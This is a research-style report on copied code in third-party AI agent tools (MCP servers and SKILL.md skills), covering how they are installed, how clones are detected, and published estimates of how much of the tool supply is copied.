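# Copied code in third-party agent tools: inherited security flaws, unsafe defaults and unclear licences

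## Agent tools and how they are shared by copying

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions, such as reading a file or querying a database, and use the results to decide what to do next. The model itself only produces text, so it acts through agent tools, which are software or written instructions that let an agent act on outside systems. Third parties write many of these tools and publish them on GitHub, the main hosting site for open-source code. Two kinds, the MCP server and the skill, have spread widely since 2024.

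Developers often share these tools by copying files from one repository (a project's folder of code and its history) to another. Copying is quick, and open-source licences generally allow it. But a copied file has no working link to its source. It can contain a security flaw from the original, miss the later fix, and lose the author's name and licence terms.

### What a server and a skill contain

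The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within about six months (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026, *@SKILLS*). An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through this protocol. Under the MCP specification, each tool has a name, an input schema (a formal statement of which values the tool accepts) and usually a plain-language description. The July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool named `get_weather`, which has a short description about current weather and a single input, a text value containing a city name or zip code.

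The agent's software fetches this list from the server and passes it to the model, which picks a tool by matching the descriptions against the user's request. The code behind the tool runs only after that, and it is normally never part of the model's input. The descriptions often contain little information. Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems*, found that the median description among the MCP tools they collected was ten tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

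Many servers run on the user's own machine. The Model Context Protocol security guidance warns that such a server has the same privileges as the client, the agent program that started it. Unless someone has restricted that program, the server can usually reach every file and password that the user's account can. The guidance recommends, but does not require, running local servers in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with few privileges. A remote server runs on its operator's machine, and its access to the user's data and accounts depends on what the user's credentials allow.

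A skill is simpler, just a folder with a file called SKILL.md that holds instructions for one type of task. Agent Skills' *Specification* divides the file into a short block of labelled fields at the top, called the front matter, and free text below. Only the name and description fields are required. The licence field is optional, and there are no separate fields for author and version. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. One of Anthropic's own skills, `web-artifacts-builder`, contains a description of the web pages it helps to build, a note that the licence terms are in a separate file, and numbered steps in which the agent runs two scripts from the same folder.

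When a session starts, the agent loads only the name and description of each skill, about 100 tokens per skill. It reads a skill's full instructions if the model matches the task to that skill, and opens scripts and other files as needed.

The agent follows a skill's text and runs its scripts, so both work with whatever access the agent already has. The specification also has an experimental field in which a skill's author can list tools as approved in advance. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes a notation for placing a command inside SKILL.md. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs that command on the user's machine before the model reads the instructions.

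### From a repository to an agent's folder

The skill `web-design-guidelines`, for example, is in a public GitHub repository belonging to Vercel, a web-hosting company. To install it, a user types one command naming the repository. Vercel's installer, *skills*, then looks for the coding agents on the user's machine and puts the skill where each agent will find it. For Claude Code, that is the folder `.claude/skills/` inside the current project. Vercel also runs skills.sh, a directory that indexes skills in public repositories and ranks them by how often people install them. The ranking uses data that, according to skills.sh's *CLI Reference*, the installer collects by default.

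The user can then either give every agent its own independent copy or, as Vercel recommends, keep a single local copy and place links to it in the agents' folders. With links, there is only one set of files to update, but both methods copy the files from the repository to the user's disk. Yin and colleagues counted 54 different project folders across the 75 agents that the installer supported, all for the same file format, which helps explain why one machine can end up with several copies of one skill.

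By default, the skill goes into the project rather than the user's personal folder, so that the user can commit it (save it to the project's history) and share it with a team. If the project is public, a second public repository now contains a copy of the skill, and the next person may well copy it from there.

Other ways of installing agent tools also involve copying. The install command in Open Skill Index's *Claude-skill-registry claude-plugins-reference-2026*, a listing in another directory, downloads a whole repository into a temporary folder and copies out the skill's subfolder without the version history. Claude Code can also install plugins, which are bundles that may contain both skills and MCP servers, from catalogues called marketplaces. It normally copies the plugin's directory to a cache during installation, according to Anthropic's instructions for marketplace owners.

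Some installers record where a skill came from. Vercel's keeps a lock file that lists each installed skill with its source and a hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if they change. This format is not part of the published skill standard, according to *lock files*, the documentation for agentskills-cli, a separate installer that shares it. The lock file is also stored outside the skill's own folder, so anyone who copies just the folder leaves the record behind. GitHub's `gh skill` command, introduced in April 2026, instead writes the repository and version into SKILL.md itself, so they are copied with the file. A skill with such a record is about halfway to being a proper dependency, because an update command can compare it with its source. If somebody copied the skill by hand, GitHub's *gh skill update* has to ask the user where it came from.

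People more often install MCP servers as packages, each identified by a name and version number. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the official MCP Registry contains only entries that point to packages on npm, PyPI or Docker Hub, not the code itself. The copying tends to happen before installation, when a developer builds a server from a template or someone else's server and publishes it under a new name.

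### What a copy leaves behind

Developers usually reuse software by declaring it as a dependency. A developer who needs a library for reading PDF files writes its name, and usually its version, in a manifest, a small file that lists what the project relies on. A program called a package manager reads the manifest and fetches the library. The developer could instead copy the files from the library's repository into the project. At first, the software works the same either way.

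*File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that a package manager makes visible and a file copy does not: origin, maintenance, known vulnerabilities and licence. The study covered ordinary open-source software, not agent tools. The researchers sampled 0.1% of the changes in a very large archive of public code, looked for files whose exact contents had already appeared in another project, and found 690,500 copy events.

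A manifest records a library's origin by naming it, but a copied file's origin is recorded only if someone writes it down, and few people do. Only 4.25% of the copy events had a recorded pointer to a source, and 1.97% had one that also specified the version. However, 28.9% of the sample consisted of matches that the researchers attributed to coincidence or to automatically generated files, so there may be no source to name. Going by their breakdown, excluding these matches and the unclassifiable cases raises the share with a pointer to about 5.5%. The true share is probably somewhat higher still, because their detector read only part of each file.

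A package manager can show that a newer release exists, and automatic updaters can propose the change, but nobody gets such a notice about a pasted file. In the typical copy event, the newest of the copied files that the researchers checked was 155 days old when copied, and in 38.5% of cases it was over a year old. An old file may be finished and need no changes, but the person holding the copy cannot easily tell whether it is finished or neglected.

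Vulnerability scanners mostly work from the manifest too. They match its names and versions against public lists of known flaws, so they have nothing to match for a file the manifest doesn't list. PointCloudLibrary, a library for handling 3D scans, contained code copied from the compression library zlib, including the flaw CVE-2016-9840. The zlib project had fixed the flaw, but the copy remained unfixed for nearly nine years.

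Licence information is lost in much the same way. A package normally declares its licence in its metadata, but a single file copied from a project may not include the project's licence. A study by He and colleagues found that Discourse, a program for running online forums, includes a file under the Apache 2.0 licence in a repository under version 2 of the GPL, with no record of where the file came from. They class the two licences as incompatible, so anyone who repackages Discourse inherits the conflict without being told about it.

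Declared dependencies can still be unsafe. An earlier study cited by He and colleagues found that 81.5% of systems had not updated dependencies with known vulnerabilities. A package manager shows developers the problem, though they may ignore it, whereas a copied file usually triggers no warning.

### Forks, vendored libraries, templates and listings

The word "copy" covers several practices, and they lose different amounts of this information.

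A fork is a copy of a whole repository, including its history, that someone then develops separately. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), from George Washington University's open-source office (GW OSPO), describes a scientific-writing skill with more than a hundred forks. Duncan Brown of Syracuse University made one of them for physicists. He kept the licence, gave his version a number and wrote a history file explaining what he had changed and why. His fork is a good example of careful copying, but it may not be typical of the others.

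Vendoring means copying someone else's library into a project's own folders while its authors continue to maintain the original elsewhere. The zlib code above is the kind of case where this goes wrong. Among vendored copies whose history showed a motive, He and colleagues classed about 70% as attempts to work around an original that was broken, slow or unresponsive. Only about one in ten vendored copies came with a record of its source.

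A starter template is a skeleton project that its author publishes for others to copy and fill in. Nobody expects the new project to keep up with later changes to the template. Two MCP servers built from the same template may therefore share a lot of code even if their developers don't know of each other.

The number of marketplace listings is a poor guide to how many different tools exist. A listing is a catalogue entry, usually with a link to a repository, and several marketplaces can list the same repository without anyone copying its code. Kim and colleagues gathered MCP servers from three marketplaces (MCP.so, MCPServers.org and MCP Market) and skills from a fourth, SkillsMP, and traced every listing to its GitHub repository before comparing any code. They still could not treat each repository as independent work, because some were lightly altered versions of others.

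### How many skills there are

*GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of SKILL.md files so far. In July 2026, nine months after Anthropic introduced the format, the study found 3,797,117 of these files in 282,200 public GitHub repositories belonging to 195,841 accounts.

GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results per query, and its own estimate of the total was about 349,000, less than a tenth of what the researchers eventually retrieved. They split the search by file size until every slice was small enough to download in full. They then hashed each file and grouped files with identical contents, which left 1,877,981 distinct texts. Just over half of the files are exact duplicates of another. For each group, they collected the full text and folder contents of one representative file, which they do not assume is the original. Because they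 looked inside only one folder per group, the dataset cannot show whether two identical SKILL.md files come with the same scripts.

The total is a lower bound. It leaves out private repositories, and GitHub's search skips inactive projects and any fork with no more stars (users' bookmarks) than its parent, so most of those hundred forks of the writing skill are probably missing. However, the total wrongly includes some files that are older than the format, among the 1.4% with a variant spelling such as `skill.md`.

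Other counts differ widely because they cover different things. Yin and colleagues, also in July 2026, found 56,804 skills in the 1,133 repositories indexed by community registries such as skills.sh. GW OSPO reported in August that community directories listed about 1.9 million. Skills have no central registry, as Destefanis and colleagues note. They also say that skills have no package manager, which is slightly too strong because Vercel and GitHub provide installers. But these installers fetch skills from any repository the user names, and nobody has to review a skill first. When GitHub launched `gh skill` as a public preview, it said that it does not verify skills and that they may contain hidden instructions or malicious scripts (GitHub, 2026).

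So the person who installs the skill has to check it themselves, and it may be a copy of a copy. They must work out whether it is safe to run, whether a fix for a flaw in the original will ever reach their copy, and whether they may use it at all and on whose terms.

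## What counts as a copy, and how copies are detected

A person who suspects that one tool is a copy of another often has only the two folders to compare. The folders may contain identical files, or they may be clones, meaning they are substantially similar. One may be a copy of the other, meaning that history or other evidence shows where it came from. Or two developers may have written similar tools independently because both used the same framework or connected to the same outside service.

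These descriptions overlap. Most copies are also clones, but a copy is still a copy even if a developer rewrites nearly every sentence. Identical files usually come from copying, but in their sample, He and colleagues attributed more than a quarter of the exact matches to coincidence or to automatically generated files.

Independently written code can look alike because an API (the set of requests that a service or library accepts) leaves little room for variety. Two developers who each write an MCP server for the same weather service must send the same parameters to the same addresses and unpack the same reply. In *Cloning by accident*, Al-Ekram, Kapser and colleagues (2005) looked for shared code in nine text editors and in eight window managers, the programs that arrange windows on a screen. To their surprise, they found little real copying between projects, but they did find a significant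 number of "accidental" clones, fragments that matched because a library could only be called in a certain way. Those were C programs from twenty years ago, and MCP servers are probably more prone to accidental clones. Kim and colleagues classed 76.6% of MCP tools as data retrieval or API interaction, work in which the outside service determines much of the code.

### Identical files and cryptographic hashes

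Identical files are easy to find by comparing their hashes, as Destefanis and colleagues did for SKILL.md files. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 always gives identical files the same hash, and practically never gives two different files the same one.

Any edit defeats this method. In an example from the ssdeep Project's *Getting Started with ssdeep*, a 4,274-byte text file is copied and one character is added to the end of the copy. The two files then have completely different codes under MD5, an older hash function. A new version number or a stray blank line in a skill would have the same effect. An exact match is therefore strong evidence that two files are the same, but the lack of one is almost no help in judging whether they are related.

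### Four types of clone

Researchers who study ordinary code sort clones into four types by how much has changed. Looking for edited duplicates as well as exact ones is useful because, as *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research* (Roy and Cordy, 2007) points out, when someone finds a bug in one fragment, every similar fragment needs checking for it.

*Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapts the four types to skills. It divides a SKILL.md file into metadata (the front matter), prose instructions and code blocks, because someone who copies a skill may change one of these without changing the others.

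| Type | In ordinary code | In a skill |
|---|---|---|
| I | Identical except for layout and comments | Nearly word for word the same in metadata, prose and code |
| II | Names or fixed values changed | Cosmetic relabelling in metadata or code, with the structure kept |
| III | Statements added, removed or changed | Partial edits to one or more parts, with the core workflow kept |
| IV | Same behaviour, written differently | A transformed version with the same capability and some correspondence between the parts |

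Their example of Type I is Anthropic's `docx` skill, for Word documents. The GitHub user davila7 has a fork with an identical 20,056-character SKILL.md file. For Type II, they give `slack-gif-creator`, a skill for making animated GIFs. In one fork, the 17,056-character file differs only by one added metadata line, which assigns the skill to a category. They illustrate relabelled code only with an artificial case, in which a program changed the name of an imported module.

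The Type III example is a spreadsheet skill, `xlsx`. The person who forked it added about 2,700 characters, including an instruction to load another skill from their own setup, but left the original 10,600-character workflow unchanged.

The hardest example is `idor-testing`, a skill for finding insecure direct object references (IDOR). An IDOR flaw lets a website user open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. The original skill, by a developer called zebbern, had 26 code blocks, making up about half of the file. A second developer moved all the code into 24 separate files and replaced much of the prose with links to them. The new SKILL.md has no code blocks, but it keeps the original description, and its metadata still names zebbern as the author. Zhu and colleagues class the pair as Type IV.

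The definition of Type IV is also unclear. In the adapted table, a Type IV skill must be a transformed version, which suggests that one skill came from the other. Elsewhere, Zhu and colleagues define the type as skills with the same functional intent but a substantially different implementation, a definition that two independent skills for IDOR testing could meet. The researchers exclude pairs that share only a topic or category, and they call Type IV the least certain of the four types.

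### Jaccard similarity

To find edited clones, a program needs a score for how similar two tools are. Jaccard similarity is one of the simplest. It treats each tool as a set of distinct tokens, here words and symbols, and divides the number of tokens that both sets contain by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one tool has 200 distinct tokens, another has 180, and they share 150. Together they have 200 + 180 − 150 = 230 distinct tokens, so the similarity is 150/230, or about 65%.

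Kim and colleagues calculated this for whole repositories. They first removed comments, converted everything to lower case, and left out build output and dependency folders, because two projects could otherwise match just by containing the same library. They also dropped repositories with fewer than 50 tokens, where a few shared words could produce a high score.

Because a set has no order, moving functions or files around does not change the score. Renaming changes it because each new name is a new token, and adding unrelated code changes it too. If someone copies an entire tool of 200 distinct tokens into a project that ends up with 1,000, the score is 200/1,000, or 20%, even though the project contains every token of the original. Unrelated servers built on the same framework often score too high because they share a lot of vocabulary.

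### Fuzzy hashing with ssdeep

A fuzzy hash is a short code that changes only a little when the file changes a little. Kornblum (2006) introduced the method behind ssdeep, a widely used fuzzy-hashing program, to find modified versions of known files in computer forensics.

*ssdeeper* (Jakobs, Lambertz and Hilgert, 2022) describes how the program ssdeep compares files. ssdeep slides a seven-byte window through each file, computes a number at each position, and cuts the file wherever that number meets a certain condition. It then hashes each piece and keeps one character of the result, which produces a string of up to 64 characters for the whole file. To compare two files, it counts the edits needed to turn one string into the other and converts that count into a score from 0 to 100.

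Each cut's position depends only on the seven bytes in the window. A sentence inserted near the top of a file therefore changes one or two pieces, and the later cuts fall in the same places as before. ssdeep gives the file with one extra character a score of 99. ssdeep Project also compares the source code of ssdeep with that of md5deep, an earlier program by the same developer. Three files match, with scores of 94, 57 and 35, and the guide explains that he reused the code. It also warns that matching files are not necessarily related, and that someone should examine every matching pair.

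Fuzzy hashing can also miss copies. The program sets the size of the pieces according to the length of the file, so it usually can't compare two files if one is more than about four times as long as the other. It also finds no match unless the two files' strings share a run of seven characters. As Jakobs and colleagues note, small edits spread through a file can break up every such run, even if most of the text is the same. Rearranging the contents lowers the score too.

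*SkillTrace* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both measures on pairs of skills with known changes. The paper set each cut-off so that about 5% of independent skills with the same function would be flagged by mistake.

| What happened to the skill | Flagged by Jaccard | Flagged by ssdeep |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata rewritten | 100% | 100% |
| Files and sections reorganised | 100% | 77% |
| Code kept, documentation rewritten | 92% | 47% |
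| Documentation kept, code replaced | 74% | 16% |
| Everything rewritten by a language model | 32% | 2% |

Both measures catch copies with few changes, but Jaccard works much better than ssdeep on copies that have been edited more heavily. A complete rewrite evades ssdeep almost every time and Jaccard about two times in three. This matters because a language model can now rewrite a skill in moments.

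### Checking the pairs by hand

Scores cannot be used to distinguish a copied function from the standard opening code that every project in a framework needs. Kim and colleagues therefore sampled code from different score ranges and had people read it, following a fixed procedure.

The annotators first compared folder layout and file names, which could suggest copying but not prove it. They then read the main source files for shared functions, control flow and request handling. They discounted any similarity that standard framework code, dependency lists, generated files or setup code could explain. They also checked whether the two tools did the same job and whether their differences were superficial. A clone could have renamed parts, changed settings and small local rewrites, but not a major change of architecture. The annotators counted a pair as a clone only if several kinds of evidence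 suggested that substantial code had been reused.

In the highest Jaccard range (80% and above), 12 of 20 sampled pairs of MCP repositories passed this test. For ssdeep, 17 of 20 did. So even a very high score can be a false alarm, and a study that counted pairs as clones based on Jaccard scores alone would be wrong fairly often.

The procedure handles boilerplate well, but it is less reliable for code dictated by an API. It counts building requests and reading replies as substantial code, although independent programs for the same service have to do both in much the same way. Some accidental clones may therefore have been labelled as reuse. The annotators also did not need evidence from the projects' histories, so the label means only that a careful reader believes the clone is reuse. Kim and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed with each other.

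By contrast, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) report in *From Registry to Repository* that two of them agreed on 90% of a sample of 30 pairs. They were matching skills in ordinary projects to skills listed on skills.sh, using a score based on the longest sequence of characters that two texts share. They judged 28 of the 30 pairs to be genuine reuse, though the scores were only between 0.1 and 0.3. All 30 pairs they sampled with scores below 0.1 were independent.

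Those are very low scores for genuine reuse. Kim and colleagues found no clones among the 20 pairs of MCP repositories they sampled with Jaccard scores between 20% and 40%. The two studies used different measures and also compared different kinds of pairs. Gao and colleagues compared only skills with the same name, which is already a good sign that one came from the other, whereas Kim and colleagues compared every repository with every other. A cut-off that works in one study may therefore not work in another.

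### SkillReuse, a detector for skills

Zhu and colleagues built a detector, SkillReuse, for cases where only part of a skill still resembles the original. It scores the metadata, prose and code separately, then combines the scores.

For each part, the program counts the words and gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection (TF-IDF), so "idor" counts for a lot and "file" for little. The program then compresses these weights into a list of 256 numbers, in which words that tend to occur together have a similar effect, and compares the lists from the two skills. The resulting score is normally between 0 and 1. For the `idor-testing` pair, the scores are about 0.95 for metadata, 0.60 for prose and 0 for code.

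A plain average of these would be 0.52, which is not very impressive for a pair in which one skill certainly came from the other. SkillReuse instead feeds eight numbers into a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that turns a weighted sum into a probability:

P(clone) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of eight numbers, and the model learns the list of weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. Three of the numbers are the scores for metadata, prose and code. Another three are the products of each pair of scores, which let the model increase its output further when, for example, metadata and prose are both similar. For `idor-testing`, the product of the metadata and prose scores is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, and the two products involving code are zero. The seventh number is a TF-IDF score for the whole file, treated as a single text. The eighth compares the overall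 shape of the files, such as their length and number of code blocks.

Zhu and colleagues say that the model learns to treat missing code as a lack of evidence, not as a sign of difference, but their formula only partly supports this. The code score is zero if either skill has no code, and also if both have code with nothing in common. Only the comparison of overall shape can help the model tell these cases apart.

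The code score mattered little in their tests. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that are real clones) with recall (the share of real clones that the detector flags). Removing the code score and retraining the model lowered F1 by only 1.0 percentage point, while removing the comparison of overall shape lowered it by 4.9 points.

Once SkillReuse has flagged a pair, fixed rules assign it one of the four types. These rules can give odd results. For example, if a copy of a skill with no code keeps the instructions word for word but has a thoroughly rewritten description, the rules may label the pair Type IV, the category for the deepest changes. Zhu and colleagues present the labels only as rough descriptions, and none of their main results depend on them.

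### How well SkillReuse performs

The researchers tested their detector, SkillReuse, on 300 pairs of skills, half of them clones. It found 139 of the 150 clone pairs and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 150, which gives an F1 score of 0.939. TF-IDF, applied to each whole file as a single text, scored 0.881. MinHash, which quickly estimates Jaccard similarity, scored 0.792 using runs of five characters.

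All 11 clones that SkillReuse missed were Type IV. It found 81% of the clones of this type, compared with 19% for MinHash, but MinHash is a weak baseline here because it depends on shared strings of characters, which a rewrite removes. Plain TF-IDF found 67%, so separating the parts of the skill probably brings a useful but modest improvement.

The F1 of 0.939 also somewhat overstates how well the model performs. When the researchers tested it on pairs held back during fitting, the average F1 was 0.920. When they extended the benchmark to 450 pairs with the same procedure, F1 dropped to 0.886. The best simpler method scored 0.850 on the larger set, so the model's lead shrank from 5.8 points to 3.6. Most of the loss was in Type IV, where SkillReuse found about 75% of the clones in the larger set.

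A bigger concern is that half of the 150 clones in the benchmark's first version were synthetic. The other 75 came from real GitHub forks. The synthetic clones were made by applying seven fixed kinds of edit to real skills. One replaced names, another removed the code and kept only the section headings, and a third had a language model paraphrase the whole skill. Nobody can dispute where a synthetic clone came from. But people who adapt a skill for their own work make messier changes, as the developer who split up `idor-testing` did, so a good score on synthetic clones may not carry over to real adaptations.

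Zhu and colleagues made 100 of the unrelated pairs difficult by choosing skills from the same category, but they used only pairs with similarity between 0.15 and 0.45. This leaves out independent skills that look very much alike, which a detector is most likely to misclassify. The benchmark therefore can't show how often SkillReuse wrongly labels an accidental clone as a copy.

Real collections also contain far more unrelated pairs than clones. The 137,470 skills the researchers later analysed form about 9.4 billion pairs. Suppose one pair in a thousand is a clone, and a detector finds every clone but also flags one in a thousand of the unrelated pairs. About half of its results would then be wrong. For the large analysis, Zhu and colleagues used a stricter cut-off, at which about 98% of flagged pairs in the benchmark were real clones. They acknowledge that this share may differ in a collection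 where most pairs are unrelated.

### From similarity to derivation

All these scores are the same in both directions. If A is 65% similar to B, then B is 65% similar to A, so the score cannot show which came first. It also cannot rule out that both developers started from the same template. Zhu and colleagues therefore say that their detector establishes similarity, not derivation.

Chen and colleagues built SkillTrace to get closer to detecting derivation. It separately compares two skills' wording, their scripts and commands, and how they operate, meaning what triggers them, the order of their steps, and the tools and files those steps use. A language model extracts the description of how each skill operates, once per skill. SkillTrace flags a pair if any of the three is more similar than is usual for independent skills that do the same job. It also reads the scripts and reference documents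 in the folder, while SkillReuse reads only SKILL.md, so in a case like `idor-testing` it would at least have the relocated code to compare.

SkillTrace had an F1 of 0.898 on 820 derived pairs and 751 independent ones, compared with 0.783 for Jaccard and ssdeep combined. It flagged 78% of the skills that a language model had completely rewritten, but also 10% of the independent pairs with the same function, because each pair has three chances to be wrongly flagged. Many of the derived pairs were again artificial.

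Of the three, similarity in how the skills operate was the best single clue to a complete rewrite, but it can also match skills that were written independently. Two people who write a skill for converting documents will probably both have the agent open the file, convert it and check the result. For that reason, Chen and colleagues did not use this kind of similarity to select pairs when they searched 36,446 real skills. They describe the pairs that SkillTrace flags as candidates for human review.

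Proof of copying has to come from outside the comparison, for example from GitHub's record of a fork, dated commits or a credit to the original author. In the `idor-testing` case, the fork record and zebbern's name in the metadata prove that it was copied, even though the code score is zero. Most copies have no such record. Git history can still show which repository had a skill first, but a given copy may have come from a different one. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) checked a reconstruction based on git history against the records of skill installers, and the reconstruction matched the recorded source in only 26.7% of cases.

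## How much of the tool supply is copied

Published estimates of the copied share range from almost none to two-thirds, in large part because researchers counted different things, such as identical files, similar files, or whole repositories with similar code. Most of the figures count clones without confirming that they were copied, since few studies checked the history of the tools they matched.

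| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | MCP repositories very similar to another developer's | 5.9% |
| Gao and colleagues | Skills in ordinary projects that match a skill on skills.sh | 16.0% |
| Seddik | Repositories that share at least one skill with another | 35.8% |
| Destefanis and colleagues | SKILL.md files left over after keeping one file per text | 50.5% |
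| Zhu and colleagues | Skills on SkillsMP similar to at least one other | 66.8% |

### Repositories of MCP servers

Kim and colleagues compared 7,508 MCP repositories with one another, excluding pairs by the same developer. The table below shows their hand-check results for each range of scores. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how far the true clone rate could plausibly be from the rate in such a small sample.

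| Score | Pairs by Jaccard | Clones among 20 checked | Pairs by ssdeep | Clones among 20 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and above | 758 | 12 (39–78%) | 517 | 17 (64–95%) |
| 60–80 | 9,054 | 6 (15–52%) | 2,194 | 9 (26–66%) |
| 40–60 | 107,481 | 5 (11–47%) | 4,403 | 3 (5–36%) |
| 20–40 | 1,033,069 | 0 (0–16%) | 1,584 | 1 (1–24%) |
| Below 20 | 28,034,862 | 0 (0–16%) | 29,176,526 | 0 (0–16%) |

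The 758 pairs in the top Jaccard band involve 441 repositories, or 5.9% of the collection. The top ssdeep band involves 391, or 5.2%. These are repositories with a very similar counterpart, not confirmed clones.

However, the top band probably contains only a small part of the cloning. If a quarter of the 107,481 pairs in the 40–60 Jaccard band are clones, as in the sample of 20, that band has about 27,000 clone pairs, compared with about 450 in the top band. This estimate is very rough, with a confidence interval of about 12,000 to 50,000 pairs. The next band down is even harder to judge. The annotators found no clones there, but if 1% of its million pairs were clones, that would add another 10,000, and a sample of 20 would contain none of them about four times in five.

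The ssdeep estimate is much lower, only about 2,200 clone pairs with scores of 20 or more. Both estimates can be right, because ssdeep often misses edited copies. Most of the clones in the middle Jaccard bands may therefore have ssdeep scores near zero. They would then be mixed in with 29 million unrelated pairs, and checking 20 of those pairs would have almost no chance of finding a clone.

It is also hard to tell from the number of pairs how many repositories are involved. A group of 233 servers built from one template could produce 27,000 pairs, because each server pairs with all the others. In that case, the count would mostly reflect one popular template. The same number of pairs could instead be spread over most of the collection, which would mean that cloning is normal among MCP developers. Kim and colleagues call cloning "pervasive", but their published counts do not show which case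 is closer to the truth. They report the size of the largest linked group only for the top band, where it has 38 repositories.

The paper contains two errors that could mislead anyone citing it. It gives the number of repositories involved in high-similarity matches as 764 by Jaccard and 648 by ssdeep, but these are counts of pairs, added up across MCP servers, skills and mixed pairs. The MCP bands in the table also add up to 29.2 million pairs, although 7,508 repositories can form only 28.2 million, and fewer when same-developer pairs are excluded. The researchers may have compared the repositories before they finished filtering them, since 29.2 million pairs would require at least 7,641 repositories, but the paper does not explain the difference. The discrepancy is under 4%, much smaller than the uncertainty from the hand checks.

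The same study compared 1,353 skill repositories and found much less copying. Only two pairs had Jaccard scores of 80 or more, and both were clones. Another 94 pairs, involving 36 repositories (2.7%), were in the top band of ssdeep scores. People checked 20 of these pairs and found that 15 were clones. These figures are low partly because the study compared whole repositories, which contain nine skills on average, so a single copied skill barely raises the score.

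### A random draw from the MCP registry

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found no sign of copying between servers. The official registry listed 24,135 servers in August 2026. Afsar drew 400 at random from the 7,258 active ones that run locally and come from npm, the main package collection for JavaScript. Afsar tried to start each server once, without repairs or passwords. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools.

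Afsar then compared the tools' names and descriptions using TF-IDF. At the loosest cut-off (a similarity of 0.70), 2.8% of the tools had a near-duplicate, always on the same server. For example, one project might offer similar tools for listing, reading and creating the same kind of record. The rate between servers was 0.0% at every cut-off.

The lack of close matches among these 195 servers does not contradict the clone study, because the sample forms only 18,915 pairs. If close matches were as common in the registry as Kim and colleagues found them to be in the marketplaces, a sample of this size would contain, on average, about half a pair in the top Jaccard band.

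The middle band is a better test. If its estimated 27,000 clone pairs are real and the registry resembles the marketplaces, the draw should contain about 17 of them (8 to 33 using the confidence interval). Afsar would have missed them only if their descriptions differed, which is quite plausible. A developer who adapts a weather server for train times can keep the code that sends requests but must rewrite the descriptions. Afsar accepts that the method would miss clones with new descriptions.

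The 0.0% also leaves out word-for-word copies of a tool's text, because Afsar removed exact repeats of a name and description before measuring similarity. There were only 10 such repeats among the 2,766 tools, and some or all of them may have been within the same server, so the effect is small.

Another possible problem is that more than half of the 400 servers never offered any tools, because 150 failed to start properly and another 53 needed credentials. Abandoned copies may well be more likely to fail. Afsar checked for this by comparing the short package descriptions that every server has, and found no near-duplicates among those that started or those that did not. Afsar acknowledges that this is a weak test because it compares descriptions instead of code.

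The sample is fairly good evidence that two servers from this part of the registry rarely describe their tools in the same words, but much weaker evidence about whether they share code, which is what matters for inherited flaws.

### Identical skill files

Destefanis and colleagues count 50.5% of skill files (SKILL.md) as exact duplicates. Their totals show that this count leaves out one file for each distinct text. The share of files with at least one identical copy must therefore be higher, since it also includes the file left out of each duplicated set.

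A project that stores one skill in separate folders for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor contributes three identical files, even if its developer wrote the skill. So although half of the files are duplicates, this does not mean that half of skill developers copied someone else.

Seddik used the same dataset but counted each skill only once per repository. He also excluded forks, files without valid front matter, and files from before October 2025, when the format appeared. That left about 2.2 million cases of a repository acquiring a skill and about 1.6 million distinct skills, or roughly 1.4 repositories per skill. The full dataset has two files for every distinct text.

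In Seddik's network, 64.2% of repositories share no skill with any other. This is compatible with the 50.5% figure because copying is very uneven. He found that repositories copy whole catalogues, or large batches from them, far more often than they adopt a single skill. A few thousand bulk copiers can therefore produce many duplicate files while most repositories have none. One widely copied skill, Vercel's `web-design-guidelines`, reached 972 repositories through 12 generations of copies.

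Zhu and colleagues found far fewer exact duplicates. They downloaded skills listed on the SkillsMP marketplace and removed those with almost no content, which left 137,470. Of these, 14.6% were surplus copies in the same sense as the 50.5%. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later took a much larger snapshot of the same marketplace, in June 2026. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, they report that just 0.52% of its 1,434,046 skills were identical.

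A change in developers' behaviour is unlikely to account for the fall from 14.6% to 0.52% in one marketplace, and Jia and colleagues do not explain it. SkillsMP may have begun to leave out identical files. In June it listed 1.64 million skills, which is fairly close to the 1.88 million distinct texts that Destefanis and colleagues found on GitHub a month later, and less than half of their 3.8 million files. If so, the 0.52% measures how well the marketplace removes duplicates and has little to do with how much developers copy.

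In the June snapshot, 58.73% of skills share a name with at least one other, but 99.31% of the shared names belong to skills with different texts. *Agent Skills* (2026), an analysis of marketplace listings, similarly found that 46.3% shared a name with another listing, ignoring capital letters and special characters. Some of these will be edited copies of a popular skill and others will be independent skills with an obvious name such as "code review", so a shared name alone does not show that a skill was copied.

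### Similar skills

Zhu and colleagues ran their detector, SkillReuse, on the same 137,470 skills to count edited copies as well. At the strictest cut-off they tried, it placed 91,792 skills (66.8%) in at least one clone pair. At the loosest, the share was 89.0%.

Very short files might have matched by accident, but leaving out those under 500 bytes raised the share slightly, to 67.2%. Some accounts inflate the count by republishing large numbers of other people's skills. Without the ten largest accounts, the share was 56.1%, so they explain only part of the result.

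False matches are a more serious concern, because Zhu and colleagues do not report checking any pairs from the full collection by hand. The detector found 1.06 million clone pairs. If it wrongly flagged just one in 10,000 of the 9.4 billion possible pairs, about 940,000 of its matches would be false. The benchmark's 150 unrelated pairs are far too few to measure such a small error rate. Most unrelated skills have little in common, so the actual rate may be much lower. But a single match is enough to count a skill in the 66.8%, and without a hand check we can't easily tell how many of those matches are real.

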